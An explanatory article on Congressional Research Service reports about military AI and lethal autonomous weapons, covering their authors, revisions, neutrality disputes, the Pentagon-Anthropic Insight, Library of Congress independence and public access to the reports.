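# Congressional Research Service reports on AI and defense: authors, neutrality, public access and use in Congress

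## What is CRS, and who writes its reports on AI and defense?

The Congressional Research Service (CRS), part of the Library of Congress, is the research agency of the United States Congress. It has about 600 employees, including lawyers, economists, political scientists, scientists and reference librarians. They work for members and committees of both parties in the House and Senate, explaining policy issues and laying out options without recommending one. Since 2018, CRS has published a running series on military uses of artificial intelligence (AI) and on autonomous weapons, much of it by analyst Kelley M. Sayler.

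Congress founded CRS in 1914 at the urging of two Wisconsin legislators, Senator Robert La Follette Sr. and Representative John M. Nelson. They wanted a reference unit like the one that served their state's legislature. For decades its staff mainly supplied facts and passed on studies by other agencies and scholars. In 1970 Congress gave the agency its present name and directed it to do more research and analysis. Of its two sister agencies, the Congressional Budget Office estimates the cost of bills, and the Government Accountability Office audits and investigates federal programs. CRS rarely does fieldwork, and its analysts on AI and defense rely mostly on documents such as Pentagon directives, budget papers, hearing transcripts, the trade press and think-tank studies.

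### The kinds of text

The letters in a CRS publication number indicate its type. R marks a full-length report, which gives the background to an issue, defines its terms and sets out the decisions Congress may face. The report on AI and national security, R45178, is about 40 pages long, with a summary at the front and footnotes throughout. IF marks an In Focus, a briefing of two or three pages for a member or staffer who needs the essentials quickly. In Focus briefings that explain one defense subject are labeled "Defense Primer."

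IN marks an Insight, a short text on a current event. In August 2025, for instance, the Deputy Secretary of Defense put the under secretary for research and engineering in charge of the Pentagon's chief AI office, which had reported directly to the deputy secretary. Sayler's three-page Insight on the change, *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), traced the office's history, quoted a critic and supporters of the move, and listed steps Congress could take. One was to set in law whom the office reports to, as Congress had already done for another Pentagon technology office, the Defense Innovation Unit.

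CRS also writes confidential memoranda, each answering a question from one member or committee. It does not publish them, so outsiders see only part of what its analysts write on a subject. CRS also produces legal sidebars (short texts on points of law), infographics, videos and podcasts for Congress in general.

CRS analysts revise a public text under the same number, sometimes for years. One example is IF11150, the primer on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which are weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. A copy of the primer's congress.gov record, which Longterm Wiki keeps under the title *Section 1066 of the FY2025 NDAA*, lists 14 versions released on ten dates between March 2019 and January 2025. Anyone citing a CRS text therefore needs to give the date as well as the number.

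### From one long report to many short ones

The series began on April 26, 2018 with R45178, *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, by Daniel S. Hoadley and Nathan J. Lucas. Hoadley was at CRS as a US Air Force Fellow. Lucas managed a research section and had already written a report on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). They began with definitions of AI, because neither scholars nor the government had agreed on one, and then described its military uses in intelligence, logistics, cyberspace, command and control, vehicles and weapons. They also covered the Department of Defense's (DOD) trouble buying technology that commercial firms develop, competition from China and Russia, and the weaknesses of AI systems, including unpredictable behavior and classifiers that can be fooled by altered images. In the last part, on how much AI would change combat, they found that a few analysts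 expected little effect and more expected at least an evolutionary one.

Sayler took over the updates within a year. The first version of CRS's LAWS primer, from March 2019, already credits R45178, *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, to her, and hers is the only name on the cover of the report's November 2019 edition. A footnote in the latest traceable version, dated November 10, 2020, lists Hoadley as the original writer and Sayler as the analyst who updated it.

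Sayler kept the report's structure but revised much of its content. Hoadley and Lucas had put DOD's unclassified spending on AI at just over $600 million for fiscal year 2016. Sayler added the figure for 2021, $2.5 billion, which includes spending on autonomy. She replaced their definition of AI, which came from bills then before Congress, with a longer one that Congress had since put into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defense policy and authorizes defense spending. She added a passage on deepfakes, a question about ethics, and a definition of "human-supervised" weapons, whose operators can step in and stop an attack. She also expanded the chapter on buying AI to cover the wider difficulty of integrating it, with sections on personnel and the department's culture.

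Some sentences in R45178 barely changed from 2018 to 2020, including the statement that experts generally expect human-level AI to be "many decades" away. That statement has dated badly, since Congress used the NDAA for fiscal year 2026 to tell DOD to set up a committee to study, among other things, the AI models that could lead to such systems. CRS seems to have stopped directing readers to R45178. The report is missing from the further reading in the 2024 edition of Sayler's primer on emerging technologies, and from both the first edition (April 2026) and the November 2026 update of *Artificial Intelligence: CRS Products*, CRS's catalog of its AI work.

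Shorter texts have replaced it. The earliest, from February 2019, is Sayler's *Defense Primer: Emerging Technologies*, IF11105, which covers AI, LAWS, hypersonic weapons, directed energy weapons such as lasers, biotechnology and quantum technology in about three pages. The primer on US policy toward LAWS followed in March. *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2019), an In Focus by Zelin Liu and Michael Moodie on the United Nations talks about such weapons, came out in August. Sayler later took over that one too. The only full-length report alongside these is Sayler's *Emerging Military Technologies* (2022 edition), R46458, which also covers issues common to several technologies, such as how DOD recruits technical staff and protects inventions from theft.

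After that the series grew little for about five years. Of the 12 entries on defense and national security in CRS's November 2026 catalog, four date from 2019 and 2020, and the other eight have appeared since August 2025. Those eight include the Insight on the Pentagon's AI office and another on DOD's dispute with the AI company Anthropic. A third, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (2026), IF13151, covers AI systems that pursue a goal with limited supervision. Its main example is a spying campaign of September 2025 that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers allegedly used Anthropic's software to automate 80 to 90 percent of an operation against around 30 organizations, though according to the report, some researchers doubt the campaign was that autonomous or successful.

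In June 2026 CRS added *Artificial Intelligence (AI): Implications for Size and Composition of the U.S. Armed Forces* (IF13241). The report found no DOD statement that it intends to cut total troop numbers because of AI. It predicts that changes will come first in particular offices and specialties. Some headquarters and support work will need fewer people, while demand will rise for staff who can test, secure and monitor the systems.

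| Number | Title | Authors | First version | Latest version traced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R45178 | Artificial Intelligence and National Security | Hoadley and Lucas; later Sayler | April 26, 2018 | November 10, 2020 |
| IF11105 | Defense Primer: Emerging Technologies | Sayler | February 12, 2019 | January 6, 2026 |
| IF11150 | Defense Primer: U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems | Sayler | March 27, 2019 | March 26, 2026 |
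| IF11294 | International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems | Liu and Moodie; later Sayler | August 16, 2019 | 2024 or 2025 |
| R46458 | Emerging Military Technologies | Sayler | 2020 | February 22, 2024 |
| IN12615 | Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO) | Sayler | 2025 | December 1, 2025 |
| IF13151 | Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks | Theohary and Sayler | January 14, 2026 | July 2026 |
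| IN12669 | Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems | Sayler | March 13, 2026 | April 21, 2026 |
| IF13197 | Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 NDAA | Theohary and Sayler | April 7, 2026 | April 7, 2026 |
| IF13241 | Artificial Intelligence (AI): Implications for Size and Composition... | Kamarck and M'Bai | June 4, 2026 | June 4, 2026 |

The January revision date for IF11105 comes from Army Recognition's *U.S. Congress Signals Where the Next U.S. Wars...* (2026), and the July date for IF13151 comes from Legis1, a political news and data service. The date range for IF11294 is inferred from its place in CRS's catalog, which runs from newest to oldest. The catalog order also suggests that several of the 2026 texts have been revised again since the dates shown.

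### The authors

Before joining CRS, Kelley Sayler was a fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that works on defense. Her CNAS page lists her under its defense strategy program and its initiative on the future of warfare, and most of the publications on the page are about drones. With Paul Scharre, a specialist in autonomous weapons, she wrote two pieces about the B-21, the Air Force's new bomber, including "The B-21 Bomber Should Be Unmanned on Day 1." She does not argue for policies like this at CRS because the agency's rules forbid it.

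Her title at CRS was Analyst in Advanced Technology and Global Security until at least November 2024. By December 2025 she had the more senior title of Specialist in the same field. CRS's *Defense Primer: Emerging Technologies* (2024) includes in its further reading her reports on hypersonic weapons and quantum technology, and one on directed energy weapons that she coordinated. She has also written on biometric technologies such as facial recognition, and she wrote a 2022 report on military drones, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, with John R. Hoehn and Michael E. DeVine.

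Catherine A. Theohary, a Specialist in National Security Policy, Cyber and Information Operations, is her most frequent co-author on AI. They wrote the In Focus on agentic AI and *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), which goes through that law section by section. Daniel M. Gettinger, an Analyst in U.S. Defense Policy, writes on related subjects. Gettinger's *Department of Defense Counter-UAS* (2025) covers how DOD defends itself against drones, and *FY2026 NDAA* (2026), an Insight written with Valerie Heitshusen, tracks the bill's progress through Congress.

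Fellows from the armed services have also written for the series. Hoadley, who wrote the founding report, came from the Air Force. Ebrima M'Bai, who wrote the 2026 paper on the size of the forces with military personnel specialist Kristy N. Kamarck, was a US Army Fellow. Because a fellow wrote R45178, it changed authors within a year, and Sayler took over updating it.

### One analyst's wording, one analyst's time

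Because CRS has so few writers on this subject, their texts agree closely. Hoadley and Lucas took their definition of an autonomous weapon from Directive 3000.09, DOD's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. Sayler kept it in 2020, and CRS's *Defense Primer: U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (March 2026) still uses it. The primer's opening paragraph matches the September 2022 version nearly word for word. This consistency lets congressional staffers apply the terms they learn from one text to the next and quickly see what a revision has changed.

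Agreement between two CRS texts is also weak evidence, because the same analyst may have written both. For example, both primers state that LAWS are "not yet in widespread development," but this is one analyst's judgment repeated, and it was already in the 2022 version.

CRS papers define AI itself less consistently. In the 2024 primer on emerging technologies, Sayler wrote that policymakers generally use "AI" for a computer system "capable of human-level cognition." Two years later, she and Theohary defined artificial *general* intelligence, which they called theoretical, in nearly the same words. Kamarck and M'Bai wrote that DOD uses "AI" to mean software that analyzes large datasets, recognizes patterns, makes predictions or automates routine tasks. Only this last definition fits most of the systems DOD buys. The inconsistency is partly due to the government's lack of an official definition,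 which Sayler noted in both 2020 and 2024. An office that quotes one of these papers in a bill or a hearing should still check which definition it is using.

The other drawback is delay. DOD revised Directive 3000.09 in January 2023. The next version of the primer on the directive is dated May 15, 2023, so for roughly four months the newest CRS briefing on the subject described the old policy. CRS can move faster. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology on February 27, 2026, and Sayler's first Insight on the dispute (2026) came out two weeks later. It is hard to say how much of the difference her workload explains. CRS does not publish how its analysts divide their hours, internal review also takes time, and she may have answered questions about the new directive privately in the meantime. But the long reports, which take the most work to keep current,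 have gone longest without a revision.

More people wrote these reports as 2026 went on. In April, Sayler had written all seven entries under "AI and Defense" in CRS's catalog, one of them with Theohary. By November, she was the sole author of six of the 12 entries and a co-author of at least two more. Some of the change came from the heading, which had become "AI, Defense, and National Security" and covered subjects such as the removal of Chinese AI models from federal agencies. Sayler was still the only author of the three entries on autonomous weapons.

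## How neutral are the reports, and what does neutrality cost?

The Legislative Reorganization Act of 1970 requires CRS to work "without partisan bias." The same section of the U.S. Code requires it to help any committee that asks with the "analysis, appraisal, and evaluation of legislative proposals." The aims of that help include "determining the advisability of enacting such proposals" and estimating the probable results of the proposals and their alternatives.

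A committee that wants a judgment on whether a bill is advisable will not find one in CRS's published reports. The law allows this. CRS must help committees assess advisability when they ask, but it can do so privately. A separate paragraph of the law covers studies that CRS writes for Congress at large, sometimes on its own initiative. It calls for collecting and analyzing data "having a bearing on legislation" and does not mention advisability. The reports on AI and defense fit that paragraph better.

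The section does not forbid expert opinion, though, and officials were already arguing about the point in 1945. Louis Fisher, for many years CRS's senior specialist in the separation of powers, described that year's hearing in *Statement by Louis Fisher for the Committee on House Administration* (2019). He said the head of CRS's predecessor told lawmakers that its experts would write studies "without bias and without recommendations." A more senior Library of Congress official disagreed, comparing the experts to physicians, who sometimes have to give an opinion on a case. The agency head then conceded that an expert could offer an opinion and explain the reasons for it.

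### Neutrality against objectivity

Fisher wrote that for his first 33 years at CRS, no manager told him to keep his opinions out of his work. Between 1985 and 1995 he testified eleven times, with CRS management's approval, against proposals to let the president strike single items from spending bills. In 1992 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) estimated that such a power could have saved up to $70 billion over six years. Fisher went through the same data for Senator Robert Byrd and put the savings at $2 billion to $3 billion at most. The head of GAO then conceded that the savings could have been "close to zero." An analyst who only presented GAO's estimate alongside its critics' objections would not have corrected the error.

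CRS management took a different line in January 2004. Fisher had published an article criticizing both Congress and the Bush administration over the decision to go to war in Iraq, and a *Washington Post* column had drawn attention to it. CRS Director Daniel Mulhollan admonished him and issued a statement on the agency's standards. *More Turmoil at the Congressional Research Service*, from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes Mulhollan's fear that some analysts would become so well known for a position that CRS would be "rendered 'suspect' to those on the other side." His argument was practical, since a member who distrusts an analyst will not call, however good the analysis is.

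Fisher replied that if managers stress neutrality and balance, "there is little room for careful, expert analysis." He warned that Congress could get description from CRS and go elsewhere for anything deeper. Kevin Kosar, a CRS analyst from 2003 to 2014, later distinguished neutrality from objectivity in *The struggle between objectivity vs. neutrality continues at the Congressional Research Service*. He explained that a neutral analyst reports that one side holds X and the other Y, while an objective analyst reports what the facts and analysis indicate.

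Mulhollan had reason to worry about Congress, which pays for CRS and in 1995 had abolished another of its research agencies, the Office of Technology Assessment. Kosar thought the danger was overstated, because CRS's budget had survived even the cuts of that period. But First Branch Forecast's *CRS, AI, and Congress's Information Problem*, a newsletter article on congressional oversight of CRS, counts CRS among the agencies that lost more than 20 percent of their staff. In Fisher's case, the alarm seems to have been misplaced. A committee chairman had written to the *Post* to complain, but when Fisher called the chairman's office, he learned that the chairman objected to the column, not to Fisher's article.

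Several more disputes followed:

- In March 2006 the Library transferred Fisher from CRS to its Law Library. Kosar, in an essay on why he quit CRS, traced the move to remarks Fisher had made to a reporter about the limits of whistleblower protections.
- In 2009 Mulhollan fired Morris Davis, a division chief and former Guantanamo prosecutor, for criticizing the military commissions in the *Wall Street Journal*. According to FAS's *Behind the Scenes at the Congressional Research Service*, the Library's general counsel defended the decision on the ground that staff must protect "the appearance of objectivity and non-partisanship."
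- In 2012 CRS withdrew a report by the economist Thomas Hungerford after some members of Congress objected. He had found that cuts in the top tax rates had little association with saving, investment or productivity growth. CRS later reissued it with the conclusions intact and some of the language softened.
- In January 2018 staff sent CRS and Library leaders a memorandum complaining that on some controversial topics CRS acted as a "neutral compiler of facts and opinions." Kosar, who by then had left, signed it too.
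- In 2019 the president of CRS's union testified that authors had begun to "scale back analytically ambitious products on their own," and that reviewers told some analysts to report only what others had said.

None of these cases concerned AI. Most of the evidence comes from people who opposed the policy, and CRS did not always enforce it. Richard Grimmett, a former analyst who supported Davis in court, pointed to a 2006 memorandum that found it "unlikely" that Congress had authorized the Bush administration's warrantless surveillance. The memorandum infuriated an intelligence committee chairman, but CRS treated it as exemplary. Still, Kosar recalled that managers for a time told analysts to end reports with "observations" instead of a "conclusion," and that he and his colleagues padded their work with caveats. The 2018 report on AI and national security ends in much the same way, sorting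 analysts by how much they expect AI to change combat.

### The primer on autonomous weapons

IF11150, Sayler's primer on US policy toward LAWS, states facts firmly where she could check them against a document. CRS has written in each edition since at least 2023 that, contrary to "a number of news reports," US policy does not prohibit developing or using such weapons. The primer also corrects the common belief that DOD requires a human to control every weapon by hand. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," and a commander can meet that requirement by deciding when and where to deploy a weapon that then picks its own targets.

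These corrections matter in a debate about banning LAWS, because a member who thinks DOD has already banned them will see less need for a law. The corrections don't favor either side, since supporters of a ban can cite them to show that the current rules are loose, and opponents to show that DOD has kept its options open. The primer gives no sign that its author once argued in print for an unmanned bomber.

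Whether the United States already has such weapons is a harder question, and here the text has become less definite:

| Edition | Does the US have LAWS? | Question for Congress about the pace of development |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | It "does not currently have LAWS in its inventory" | Should it "initiate or accelerate" development? |
| January 2025 | It "is not known to currently have" them | Should it "initiate or accelerate" development? |
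| March 2026 | Officials "have not publicly confirmed" whether it has developed or is developing them | Should it "slow or accelerate" development? |

In May 2023 CRS made a claim about the US arsenal. By January 2025 it described only what the public knew about that arsenal, and by March 2026 only what officials had been willing to confirm. CRS gave no reason for the changes. Sayler may have learned of programs she could not discuss, or she may have decided that an analyst using public documents cannot rule out secret ones. The later wording is easier to defend, but it gives Congress less information. A staffer who still relies on the 2023 sentence would be repeating a claim CRS no longer makes, and would find that out only by comparing old versions, which outside archives keep.

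The closing questions changed too. "Initiate" implies that an activity has not begun, while "slow" implies that it is already under way. In 2023 and 2025 Sayler had also asked whether the weapons reviews would be adequate "if the United States chooses to develop LAWS." The 2026 edition drops that condition and asks whether they are sufficient now. Together, the new questions assume a development program that the opening paragraph treats as unconfirmed. The change may be only an editor's tidying, but it shows that an open question can contain an assumption even in a text that avoids conclusions.

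The primer describes the weapons review procedure precisely. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a covered system before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before DOD fields it. The deputy secretary can waive this review in cases of "urgent military need." The primer does not give the number of systems reviewed, the number rejected, or the number of waivers. Without those figures, a member of Congress cannot answer Sayler's question about whether the process is sufficient.

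Some of that information may reach Congress in the annual reports and waiver notices it has ordered from DOD. Opinions on the rules have to come from outside CRS. For instance, the primer repeats the directive's definitions and explains that they depend on the role of the human operator, not on how advanced the technology is. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued that the definitions need an update. Sayler could have reported that view in a CRS text, but under current practice she could not have endorsed it.

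### The Insight on Anthropic

Staying neutral was harder in IN12669, because DOD and Anthropic were in court while Sayler was writing. DOD wanted to use Anthropic's AI model, Claude, for "all lawful purposes." Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. After President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products and Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth had DOD designate it a supply-chain risk, Anthropic sued.

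In the first edition of CRS's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (March 13, 2026), Sayler reported both positions without saying which was right. She gave Anthropic's reasons in more detail than DOD's, quoting its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argued that today's AI is "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons. For DOD's reasons she relied mostly on press reports that officials feared the company would try to limit how the military used Claude. Anthropic had published a statement of its case, which probably explains some of the difference.

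She also noted that DOD is not publicly known to be using Claude, or any other leading AI model, in an autonomous weapon, and that the directive's requirement of human judgment does not mean a human must approve each attack. So the two sides were arguing about a possible future use that DOD's own policy would not automatically rule out.

Sayler then listed options for Congress. It could write the directive's requirements into law, require more notifications from DOD, or restrict money for autonomous weapons or certain uses of AI. She did not rank them, and each depends on Congress first deciding that it wants more oversight or that the risk is too high. But all of them would tighten control over DOD. The list does not include leaving the matter to the department, limiting a vendor's power to set conditions, or changing the law on supply-chain designations. Sayler still had to choose which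 options to include, so readers should not take the list as complete.

A later CRS report on the same dispute, dated July 31, offered a wider range of options. According to MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, these included oversight of DOD's power to make such designations, new legislation, and waiting for the courts. This report also endorsed none of them. By contrast, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, urged Congress to put "robust guardrails" in the next NDAA in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, published in October 2026.

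The April 21 edition was carefully balanced but contained a factual mistake. CRS told Congress that a California court had issued an injunction for Anthropic on March 26, and that an appeals court in Washington had undone it on April 8 by denying the company a stay. As Anthropic (2026) pointed out in its appeal brief, DOD had made two designations under different statutes. The California injunction blocked one, and the appeals court's denial left the other in force without affecting the injunction. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, an account by the law firm Wiley, adds that the injunction also covered the president's order to federal agencies. On April 3 the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, had announced that it was restoring access to Anthropic's products. A staffer who relied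 on the April text would have thought that the company had no court protection left.

Sayler's refusal to judge whether the government had acted legally looks wiser because the courts reached different results. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record of its reasons "slim." On August 27, Judge Rita Lin found unlawful retaliation in that case and permanently blocked the designation before her, according to news reports quoted in a defense blog post, *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026). A month later the Washington appeals court ruled for the Pentagon (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In October a bipartisan group of former officials asked that court to reconsider (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge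 D.C. Circuit to reconsider...*, 2026). Targeted News Service recorded a new edition of the Insight, IN12669, on October 7, and it is safer to cite that edition or a later one on the litigation.

### Independence from the president

Mulhollan worried about offending members of Congress, but in 2025 the pressure came from the White House. CRS is part of the Library of Congress, which serves the legislature, but the president nominates the Librarian of Congress and the Senate confirms the choice. By law, the Librarian must give CRS "complete research independence," and also appoints its director and staff and approves its budget estimates.

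On May 8, 2025, the White House fired Librarian of Congress Carla Hayden by email, about a year before her ten-year term ended. Under the Library's succession rules, her deputy, Robert Newlen, became acting Librarian (Publishers Weekly, 2025). Trump instead named Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general and his former defense lawyer, to the post. Newlen did not immediately accept the appointment as valid, according to a report excerpted by infoDOCKET (2025), and the Republican Senate majority leader said congressional leaders wanted to follow "precedent and procedure." Library employees turned away two of the president's appointees at the door, according to The Week's *Senate rejects Trump's Library of Congress takeover*.

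The contest mattered to CRS because its files hold confidential questions from members and committees, which can reveal what programs they mean to investigate and what bills they are drafting. *A Power Grab at the Library of Congress*, a commentary from the Project On Government Oversight, asked what would happen if the Justice Department, and through it the president, got access to those requests. A committee looking into a Pentagon weapons program, for example, would not want executive branch officials to read its questions in advance. The commentary noted that CRS has some insulation from the Librarian, and it presented the scenario as a risk, not as something that had happened. Representative Joe Morelle, the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees the Library, led a request for the Library's inspector general to investigate whether any congressional data had reached the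 executive branch.

Newlen has kept the post in practice. He was still signing as Acting Librarian a year later, when he asked the Senate for the Library's funding in *Fiscal 2027 Budget Request* (Newlen, 2026). He was also in charge when CRS published the Anthropic Insight, which lists ways to restrain the president's defense department.

Trump also tried to fire Shira Perlmutter, who runs the Copyright Office within the Library, and she sued. On June 30, 2026, the Supreme Court let her stay in office while her case continues. According to Roll Call's *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job* (2026), the two-sentence order did not settle whether the president can remove Library officials.

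Congress could settle who chooses the Librarian by changing the law. On June 8, 2026, the House passed a bill by voice vote that would let House and Senate leaders appoint the Librarian and let the president appoint the head of the Copyright Office instead. Roll Call's *House votes to take over librarian of Congress appointment power* (2026) noted that the bill would need enough bipartisan support in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. In November, Future Knowledge's podcast episode *The Future of the Library of Congress* still described the restructuring of the Library as a proposal. Unless the bill becomes law, the president will keep nominating the official who appoints CRS's director.

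## How did the reports become public, and what is still withheld?

The Librarian of Congress also runs the public website that carries CRS reports, but this duty dates only from 2018. Starting in fiscal year 1952, Congress used each annual funding act to bar CRS from spending money on a publication unless one of two oversight committees had approved it. CRS explained the restriction in *Congressional Policy Concerning the Distribution of CRS Written Products to the Public* (1999), saying that members should decide what to release because its analysts work as an extension of members' own staff.

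The committees applied the rule strictly. In 1978 an association of state legislatures offered to trade its research files for copies of CRS work. The joint committee that oversees the Library decided that even sending CRS briefs to an outside computer terminal would count as publishing them, and the trade never happened.

Members of Congress could hand out whatever reports they liked. In fiscal 1998, CRS sent more than 500,000 printed copies of its reports and briefs to congressional offices, which passed some of them on to constituents. Until March 2007, journalists and researchers could also ask CRS staff for a particular report. That month, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Director Daniel Mulhollan told staff to get approval from senior officials before giving anything to the public.

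Some people with access to the reports sold copies, and FAS posted the reports it could find. The University of North Texas began collecting reports from other websites in 2002, according to UNT Libraries' *About This Collection*. In October 2016 the advocacy group Demand Progress opened EveryCRSReport.com with more than 8,200 reports (The Washington Times, 2016). Congressional offices had supplied them. By March 2018 the site had 14,430 reports, according to a press release that Price (2018) reprinted in *Congressional Research Service (CRS) Reports To Become Publicly Available*.

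### The argument over publication

Daniel Schuman, a former CRS attorney who led Demand Progress's campaign to make the reports public, argued that taxpayers were paying for reports that only "the well-connected and the well-heeled" could easily get. Lobbyists could ask a friendly congressional office for a copy or buy one. Senators Patrick Leahy and John McCain had sponsored bills to release the reports since the late 1990s.

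CRS feared that publication would change what its analysts wrote. In the 1999 paper, it predicted that analysts would start writing for academics and other outside readers, and that interest groups would press them to alter their findings. Members might also make more confidential requests to keep their thinking private, leaving analysts less time for reports that all of Congress could use.

CRS also worried that publishing its reports could weaken its legal protection. The Speech or Debate Clause of the Constitution shields legislative work from the courts, but the Supreme Court had held that informing the public is not legislative work. A company that read a CRS report online might sue for the files behind it, which could include members' questions. By 1980, a Federal Trade Commission judge had already issued a "sweeping subpoena" to CRS, on behalf of oil companies, for documents about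 the oil industry, and the Senate had to direct its lawyers to defend the agency.

Mulhollan repeated several of these points in an internal memorandum in April 2007. Steven Aftergood, who ran the Federation of American Scientists' (FAS) project on government secrecy, found them "singularly unpersuasive." In *CRS Director Defends Access Restrictions*, Aftergood (2007) pointed out that campaigners were only asking for the access that commercial vendors already had. This addresses much of the legal worry, because an oil company could already buy the reports, but it does less to address the fear that analysts would write differently once publication was official. In FAS's *Contrasting Views on Public Release of CRS Reports*, Winslow Wheeler, a former GAO analyst, expected some members to frame their questions to get the report they wanted, a practice he called "rife at GAO."

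The reports on AI and defense cannot settle the question because CRS published the first, R45178, about a month after Congress ordered publication, so there are no earlier ones to compare. The number of confidential memoranda rose from 2,573 in fiscal 2017 to 2,741 in fiscal 2018 (*CRS Annual Report Fiscal Year 2018*), but the public website opened only 12 days before fiscal 2018 ended.

### What the 2018 law requires

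President Trump signed the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2018 on March 23, 2018. One provision, *Equal access to Congressional Research Service Reports* (2018), now 2 U.S.C. § 166a, requires the Librarian of Congress to run a free public website of CRS reports. Users must be able to search and sort the reports and download them in bulk. New and updated reports must go up automatically at the same time as Congress gets them, and each must show its number, date and status.

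Whether the law covers a text depends mainly on whether the text is on CRS's internal website, which any congressional office can read. The law calls every finished piece of written research there a "CRS product," but the Librarian of Congress must publish only a narrower group, "CRS Reports." That term means "a Congressional Research Service Report" or one of the agency's texts on spending bills. It excludes confidential work for a particular office and old reports that were no longer on the internal site when the law passed.

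This wording left unclear whether the Librarian had to publish short texts such as In Focus briefings and Insights, which make up most of the series on AI and defense. The law only "encouraged" CRS to hand over other nonconfidential products. But another clause of the act, reprinted in First Branch Forecast's *Transparency Provisions Inside the FY18 Appropriations Law*, defines a nonconfidential CRS product as any written research or analysis on the internal site. Schuman read the law broadly and complained when the website opened that it carried only "a fifth to a tenth" of what the law required.

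CRS had 90 days, until June 21, to give the Librarian the information needed to start the site. The Librarian then had to certify to Congress that the information had arrived. The duty to publish began 90 days after that certification, by September 19 at the latest according to First Branch Forecast. The law allowed up to 90 more days for technical problems.

The CRS director may remove authors' names as well as their contact details, but CRS removed only email addresses and phone numbers, as it told congressional staff in *Public Release of CRS Reports* (2018). Outsiders can see that Sayler wrote the primer on LAWS, but they cannot ask her about it because CRS analysts answer questions only from Congress. Reporters have to go through the agency's press contact.

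Congress also addressed the legal worry by specifying in the law that publishing a report does not waive any protection under the Speech or Debate Clause, and that only Congress can release confidential communications from CRS. Members may still publish CRS work themselves.

### From 628 reports to congress.gov

The Library opened crsreports.congress.gov on September 18, 2018, a day before the deadline. Aftergood (2018) noted in *Locomotive Idling* that the site had 628 reports, all full-length R-series reports from that year. The Washington Times (2018) found that the public could get the reports only as PDFs, while congressional staff could also read them as web text. The site had no obvious way to browse the collection, although a blank search would list everything. The public still needed the unofficial archives for In Focus briefings and Insights.

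FAS had called the change "somewhat anti-climactic" that June because most of the reports were already online, but the official site gave readers copies they could trust to be genuine and current. The Federal Depository Library Program supplies government documents to libraries across the country. Its *CRS Reports in Scope of the FDLP* explains that the program had not covered CRS reports before the law and would now catalog them.

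In March 2019 the Library added In Focus briefings and Insights to the official site, which by then had more than 2,300 reports. The Library expected to finish adding the back catalog that month (*New CRS Content Now Online*, 2019). Sayler's first In Focus on emerging technologies had come out in February, a few weeks before the site began carrying these briefings. Her primer on LAWS, dated March 27, came out the same month the site added them.

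The Library moved the collection to congress.gov, its main website for bills and laws, in March 2025. Ferguson (2025) announced the change in *Improved Public Access to CRS Reports on Congress.gov*. Each report now had its own page, with text that adjusts to a phone screen and links to the bills it mentions. Bill pages link back to related CRS work. Over the next three months the Library added email alerts, a search by product number and a page listing recent and popular reports.

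Gaps remain among the older reports. In *How can I find CRS reports?* (2026), the Library refers people looking for them to EveryCRSReport, the University of North Texas or the subscription database ProQuest Congressional. The university stopped downloading new reports in January 2019, so its collection lacks most of the series on AI and defense. Anyone who still cannot find a report can ask a member of Congress to get it from CRS.

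### What stays closed

The law opened the work that CRS writes for all of Congress. Most of its contact with Congress takes other forms, as the figures in its *Annual Report Fiscal Year 2017* (2018) show. They come from the last full fiscal year before the law:

| CRS output, fiscal 2017 | Number | Open to the public under the new rules? |
|---|---|---|
| New reports and other general products | 1,121 | Mostly |
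| Updates to them | 2,134 | Mostly |
| Confidential memoranda | 2,573 | No |
| Briefings, consultations and testimony | 5,200 | Only testimony at open hearings |
| Telephone replies | 23,481 | No |
| Email replies | 27,152 | No |

CRS wrote more than two confidential memoranda for every new general product. The phone calls and emails are harder to assess, since one reply might take a day's research and another might only refer a staffer to a published report. The totals cover every subject Congress deals with, so the number of memoranda about military AI cannot be determined from them.

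Outsiders therefore cannot see the tailored advice on the subject. If a senator asked Sayler to compare two draft amendments on autonomous weapons, her memorandum would go only to that office, and the public would not even learn that the senator had asked. Any advice on whether to pass a bill would probably stay private too, so the published reports may make the agency look more reticent than it is.

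The office that receives a memorandum can release it, but this seems to be rare. The University of North Texas collection has more than 34,000 items, two of them under the series title "CRS Memoranda," though others may be filed under different headings. Members have the most reason to release memoranda that support their own position, so those released may not be typical.

### Looking up IF11150

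A reader can find the primer on LAWS by entering its number, IF11150, in the search form for Congressional Research Service products on congress.gov. The top of the primer's page lists its type, topics, publication date, author and the laws it cites. A copy of the page that Longterm Wiki saved on March 15, 2026 gives the date as January 2, 2025 and the author as "Sayler, Kelley M." The PDF also has the date at the top, Sayler's name and job title at the end, and the version number, 14, in the last footer.

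The official site also keeps old versions. A link marked "PDF Version History" opens a list of all 14 versions, each with its own PDF. According to a Texas A&M library record for Liu and Moodie's In Focus on the UN talks, CRS report pages give access to every version published since 2018. That should cover the whole AI series, which began in April 2018.

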